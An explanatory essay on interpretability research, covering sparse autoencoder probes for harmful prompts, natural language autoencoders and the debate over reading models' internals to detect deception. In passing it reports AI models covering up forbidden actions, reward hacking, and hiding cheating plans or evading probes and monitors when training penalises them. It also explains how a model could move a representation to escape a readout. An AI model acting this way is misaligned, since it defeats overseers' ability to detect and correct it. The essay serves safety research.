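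### DeepMind's test: detecting harmful intent

SAEs are hard to evaluate because nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare their features with. In *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore tested whether SAEs could help with a task that matters outside interpretability research. They chose detecting prompts in which the user wants to do harm, including prompts disguised by a jailbreak, whether or not the model refused.

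They expected SAEs to have an edge on unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B can use all 3,584 numbers in the activation, so it has many ways to pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. A probe limited to a few SAE features, perhaps for danger or violence, should have fewer. To test this, they changed both the sources of the prompts and the disguises between training and the final test:

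| | Training (4,046 prompts) | Final test (3,850 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful), Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), a benchmark of harmless prompts that sound toxic, internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks added to harmful requests | "AIM", a television role play, a "cocky genius" character, an optimised string of characters | "Evil confidant", a prompt by the jailbreaker Pliny |
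| Instructions that make harmful text harmless | Count its words; ignore it | Repeat it in capitals; find synonyms |

The last row makes the task harder. A prompt that quotes a dangerous request and asks only how many words it contains is harmless, even though most of its text is harmful.

The ordinary probe was almost perfect, with detection scores, calculated as in AxBench, of 1.0 on the training data, 1.0 on new prompts of the same kind and 0.999 on the final test. No single SAE feature could fit the training data. A probe on about 20 features could, and it also did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Smith and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They wondered whether the SAEs were the cause, since Gemma Scope was trained on general text rather than Gemma's conversations. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half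 the gap between the two probes.

The SAE's features did not capture some of the information. When the team trained ordinary linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, the score fell by about 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat reduced the second drop to 0.039. On unfamiliar prompts, a probe on the original SAE's reconstruction would rank about 5 in 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts in the wrong order, compared with about 1 in 1,000 for a probe on the activation itself.

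Feature edits can't change what the SAE missed. A developer who tested an edit only on familiar prompts might not notice that anything was missing, because the SAE's reconstruction loses almost nothing on those prompts.

SAEs did help the team find flaws in its data, a benefit that the comparison doesn't measure. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best features for separating the two sets of prompts seemed to fire on question marks, and only the harmless examples contained questions. The team removed this and other differences in formatting before training the final probes. Otherwise the linear probe would presumably have learned the same shortcuts and done worse on the final test. But finding such shortcuts may not require an SAE either. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found similar ones by looking at the texts that most strongly activate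 a linear probe.

Smith and colleagues suspect that the sparse probes generalised worse for a mixture of reasons. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE wouldn't isolate it. The SAE may have missed some of the relevant directions or learned them badly, which better SAEs could fix. Or it may represent the shortcuts as cleanly as the real signal, so that limiting the probe to a few features doesn't favour the real signal. Someone could then prune the shortcuts by hand, as in SHIFT.

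### What DeepMind stopped and what it kept

The probing result alone would not have changed the team's plans, but others were finding the same thing. Kantamneni and colleagues had tested SAE probes on many datasets and found that they rarely outperformed other methods, and did so mainly when the labels were badly corrupted. AxBench reported discouraging results for steering. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that ordinary probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception. Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting biological misuse when it used each feature's highest activity anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this method had no consistent advantage over probes that learn which tokens to attend to.

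In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the same researchers, who had wanted SAEs to outperform other methods, say they were "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs". The improvements disappeared when they tried hard to find a strong alternative.

In March 2025, DeepMind's team made basic research on SAEs a low priority. It planned instead to compare models before and after training, and to study models deliberately trained to deceive and models that reason at length before they answer. It kept SAEs as a tool for exploring datasets and puzzling behaviour, and said it might resume the research if someone made real progress on their main faults. Matryoshka SAEs, a variant with much less feature absorption, were an encouraging sign. But the team no longer expected SAEs to transform interpretability, and it guessed that the field had invested too much in them.

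Smith and colleagues also criticise a standard way of scoring SAEs, which averages readability across all features, counting each equally. Suppose an SAE has 100,000 features, of which 96,000 each detect one pair of words and 4,000 are unreadable but do nearly all the reconstruction. The SAE scores 96%. But if each word-pair feature fires on one token in 100,000 and each unreadable feature fires on half of all tokens, a typical token activates about one readable feature and 2,000 unreadable ones. The team recommends weighting each feature by how often it fires. They also found that penalising the square of a feature's firing frequency largely eliminates features that fire constantly, but makes reconstruction slightly worse.

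These results are stronger evidence against using SAEs for detection than against using them for editing. In AxBench, linear probes were among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering, so their success in DeepMind's test doesn't necessarily make them good tools for editing.

### Pragmatic interpretability and its critics

By December 2025 the whole team had changed direction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe a move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems that must be solved for artificial general intelligence to go well. They want researchers to measure progress using tasks on today's models that stand in for those problems. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda's first example was Anthropic's work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

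DeepMind's team thinks interpretability is good at producing insights, including unexpected ones, but bad at being complete or precise, so it looks for uses that don't require completeness. For example, if a model adds a security hole to the code that monitors it, investigators need to know whether it was scheming or merely confused. That takes evidence about one incident rather than proof that the model is always aligned. The team is also interested in using model internals during training, as CAFT does, although it expects any such method to break under enough training pressure and insists on a comparison with simply getting better data. It still lists SAEs as a way to generate hypotheses.

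One critic argued in the comments that asking every project how it will have an impact steers people away from the most important science. Newton, for example, could hardly have predicted how mechanics would change the world. The critic wanted research that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and whose success people could recognise in advance. Work on test awareness might be part of a real method for fixing models, or it might drift into collecting evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders.

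A defender of the pragmatic approach replied that the vast majority of progress comes from such engineering, and that it can substantially reduce the risk from AI without a theory of intelligence. The critic doubted that this work reliably helps, since some of it could backfire and the rest might depend on luck. Someone else thought that AI safety used to lean too far towards principled approaches, but that the current generation might be leaning too far the other way.

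The history of SAEs gives some support to both sides. Comparisons with simple baselines exposed weaknesses that better reconstruction scores had hidden, and making those comparisons earlier would have saved a lot of work. But Cammarata concluded that neurons are readable partly by re-examining an old image classifier, and a demand for useful results on current language models would hardly have encouraged that work.

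### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into readable components and describing how these interact. SAEs were its best-known tool for finding the components. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explains that over the past year the team has turned to work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does some basic research on how models think and generalise.

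Part of the reason is that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is going well. Safety work also needs interpretability sooner than the old programme could provide it. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

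Researchers used to be able to answer many of these questions by reading the model's written reasoning, but that reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

One of the new tools for reading activations directly is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It works in three steps:

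1. A copy of the language model reads an activation x and writes a description of it.
2. A second copy reads only the description and produces x̂, its estimate of the activation.
3. Reinforcement learning trains both copies to bring x̂ closer to x.

Like an SAE, an NLA compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed version is text instead of a list of active features, so nobody has to label anything afterwards. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, NLAs revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. AI agents using NLAs were also better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model than agents using the alternatives, and could succeed without its training data. By contrast, SAEs had given agents little benefit in AuditBench.

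However, the training rewards descriptions only for letting the second copy rebuild the activation, whether or not they are true. A language model can also infer a lot from context, so a description like "the assistant suspects a test" might come from suspicion in the activation or from a guess that such a scenario would look suspicious. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods for reasons like this. Anthropic runs monitors based on text readouts in production, but doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

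The Jacobian lens shows which concepts a model is ready to put into words, even if it never does. Its output is words rather than sentences. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that a model keeps a small set of concepts available for reporting and flexible reasoning, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing.

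A Jacobian is a table of slopes, each measuring how much one output of a computation changes relative to a small change in one input. If raising one coordinate of the activation by 0.1 raises the score for the word "test" by 0.2, the slope is 2. If that coordinate is 3, it adds 6 to the reading for "test". Averaging these tables over many token positions gives one fixed linear map for each layer. Noisy slopes at some positions distort the average. In the October 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey therefore group similar activations, fit a separate map to each group and mostly discard the groups that give poor readings. Their version reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably.

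Both tools can suggest what a model might be thinking about, as SAE features did in the earlier audits. SAEs still have the advantage that they give each concept a fixed direction and a number. Researchers can track that number over millions of transcripts and change it in an experiment, whereas two descriptions of the same state may use different words. But even here, single neurons are a simpler alternative. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that they steer open models about as well as trained methods do, without any additional training.

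Goodfire has also moved away from selling feature edits, withdrawing its interface for steering models with SAE features in February 2026. Its paper *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) instead uses probes to detect models that cheat to earn a reward. The probes need little enough compute to run while the model works.

### The case for looking inside

Both companies are still trying to make models safer by examining their internals. The best-known argument for doing so is *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes for something like a brain scan that would reveal tendencies to lie or seek power. A deceptive model will try to look good in tests, so good answers are weak evidence that a model is honest. Its internals may be better evidence, because ordinary training rewards the answers and not the activations.

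In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, accepts that a model's outputs can mislead but doubts that its internals will give a dependable answer either. Researchers also usually have to check a readout of the internals against the model's behaviour. A capable model's deception might look quite different internally from the examples used to label a "deception" feature.

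Amodei's argument becomes more urgent as models show less of their reasoning, but the readouts don't become more accurate. Developers could protect written reasoning, for example by not training models in ways that encourage them to hide it. That would help with tasks too hard for a model to do without writing out its reasoning, but there are fewer of those with each generation.

A third argument is that understanding may generalise where training does not, because researchers who know why a model behaves well can predict what it will do in situations that no training example covers. DeepMind's test seems to count against this view, since the probe that simply learned from labelled examples generalised almost perfectly and the supposedly more interpretable one didn't. But the labels in that test were correct, and DeepMind had used an SAE to help remove the obvious shortcuts. SHIFT is better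 evidence for the argument, because a person could tell profession from gender by reading the features, even though the training data gave no way to separate them.

### The case against relying on it

Partial understanding can reveal a problem but can't show that there isn't one. Suppose that 10% of models like the one under test have a dangerous hidden aim, and that an audit of their internals finds such an aim 60% of the time and never gives a false alarm. After a clean audit, the probability of a hidden aim is

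0.1 × 0.4 / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9) ≈ 4.3%

which is an improvement, but far from a certificate of safety. Worse, nobody knows the 60%. Researchers can measure it only on aims that they planted themselves, and a real one may be harder to find.

Nanda proposes treating interpretability as one layer of defence among several. If behavioural tests miss 30% of hidden aims and the internal audit misses 40%, together they miss only 12%, provided their failures are independent. The probability of a hidden aim after two clean results would then be about 1.3%. If the audit missed every aim that the behavioural tests missed, it would add nothing, and the probability would be 3.2%. An internal method is therefore most valuable when it fails in different cases from developers' existing tests, even if it is less accurate overall.

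Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie goes further in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). He argues that other approaches to detecting deception are more promising, and that deception might not be located in any part of the network. It could arise from a model's interactions with its surroundings, with each step looking innocent. This possibility is more serious for agents, because they do much of their planning in text. Researchers can still monitor an agent's internal state at each step, but someone has to recognise the pattern across steps.

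Since Ségerie wrote, simple baselines have also weakened some of the best results for SAEs. Deleting gendered words from the biographies does well on the professor and nurse task that SHIFT solved. In Anthropic's auditing game, searching the training data by meaning was a good substitute for an SAE. These results count against SAEs in particular, and they also suggest that fewer tasks need a method that looks inside the model than researchers had thought. Linear probes have found shortcuts in datasets, which limits the usual defence that such baselines work only for someone who already knows what to look for.

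### Training a model against a readout

If training penalises whatever a deception readout detects, a model can avoid the penalty by becoming honest or by representing deception differently. For example, if a probe has direction w = (1, 0) and training adds the penalty (w · h)², a deceptive plan with activation h = (3, 0) receives a penalty of 9. If the model moves the same plan to (0, 3), and later layers learn to read it there, the penalty falls to zero but the behaviour doesn't change. A layer with 3,584 dimensions has 3,583 independent directions perpendicular to the probe's.

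Experiments show that this danger is real. In 2025, OpenAI penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat and found that, with enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer wrote the plans in its reasoning. Other researchers have used prompts and training to make a model's activations look normal to probes and SAE-based monitors while its harmful behaviour continued. Something similar seems to have happened in *BLOCK-EM*, where misalignment returned through features that the penalty didn't cover.

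Training a model against a lie detector doesn't always teach it to evade the detector. In experiments, models became more honest when the detector was accurate enough and training kept their outputs close enough to the originals. Developers can also run the detector on a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the new model's text. The new model then can't evade detection by changing its own activations, although it can still learn to write text that fools the copy.

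Amodei compares interpretability to a test set, the examples that machine-learning researchers hold back from training so that they can measure how well a model handles data it hasn't seen. He therefore recommends that developers be very hesitant to train on interpretability results, because those results would no longer be an independent check on the model.

Editing features after training doesn't create this pressure, because the weights never adapt to the edit. But using the readout to choose between models creates some, even if no model trains on it. If a developer trains twenty versions and releases the one with the lowest reading for deception, that version may be the most honest, or it may be the one whose deception the readout is worst at detecting. A second readout that wasn't used to make the choice would help distinguish these cases.
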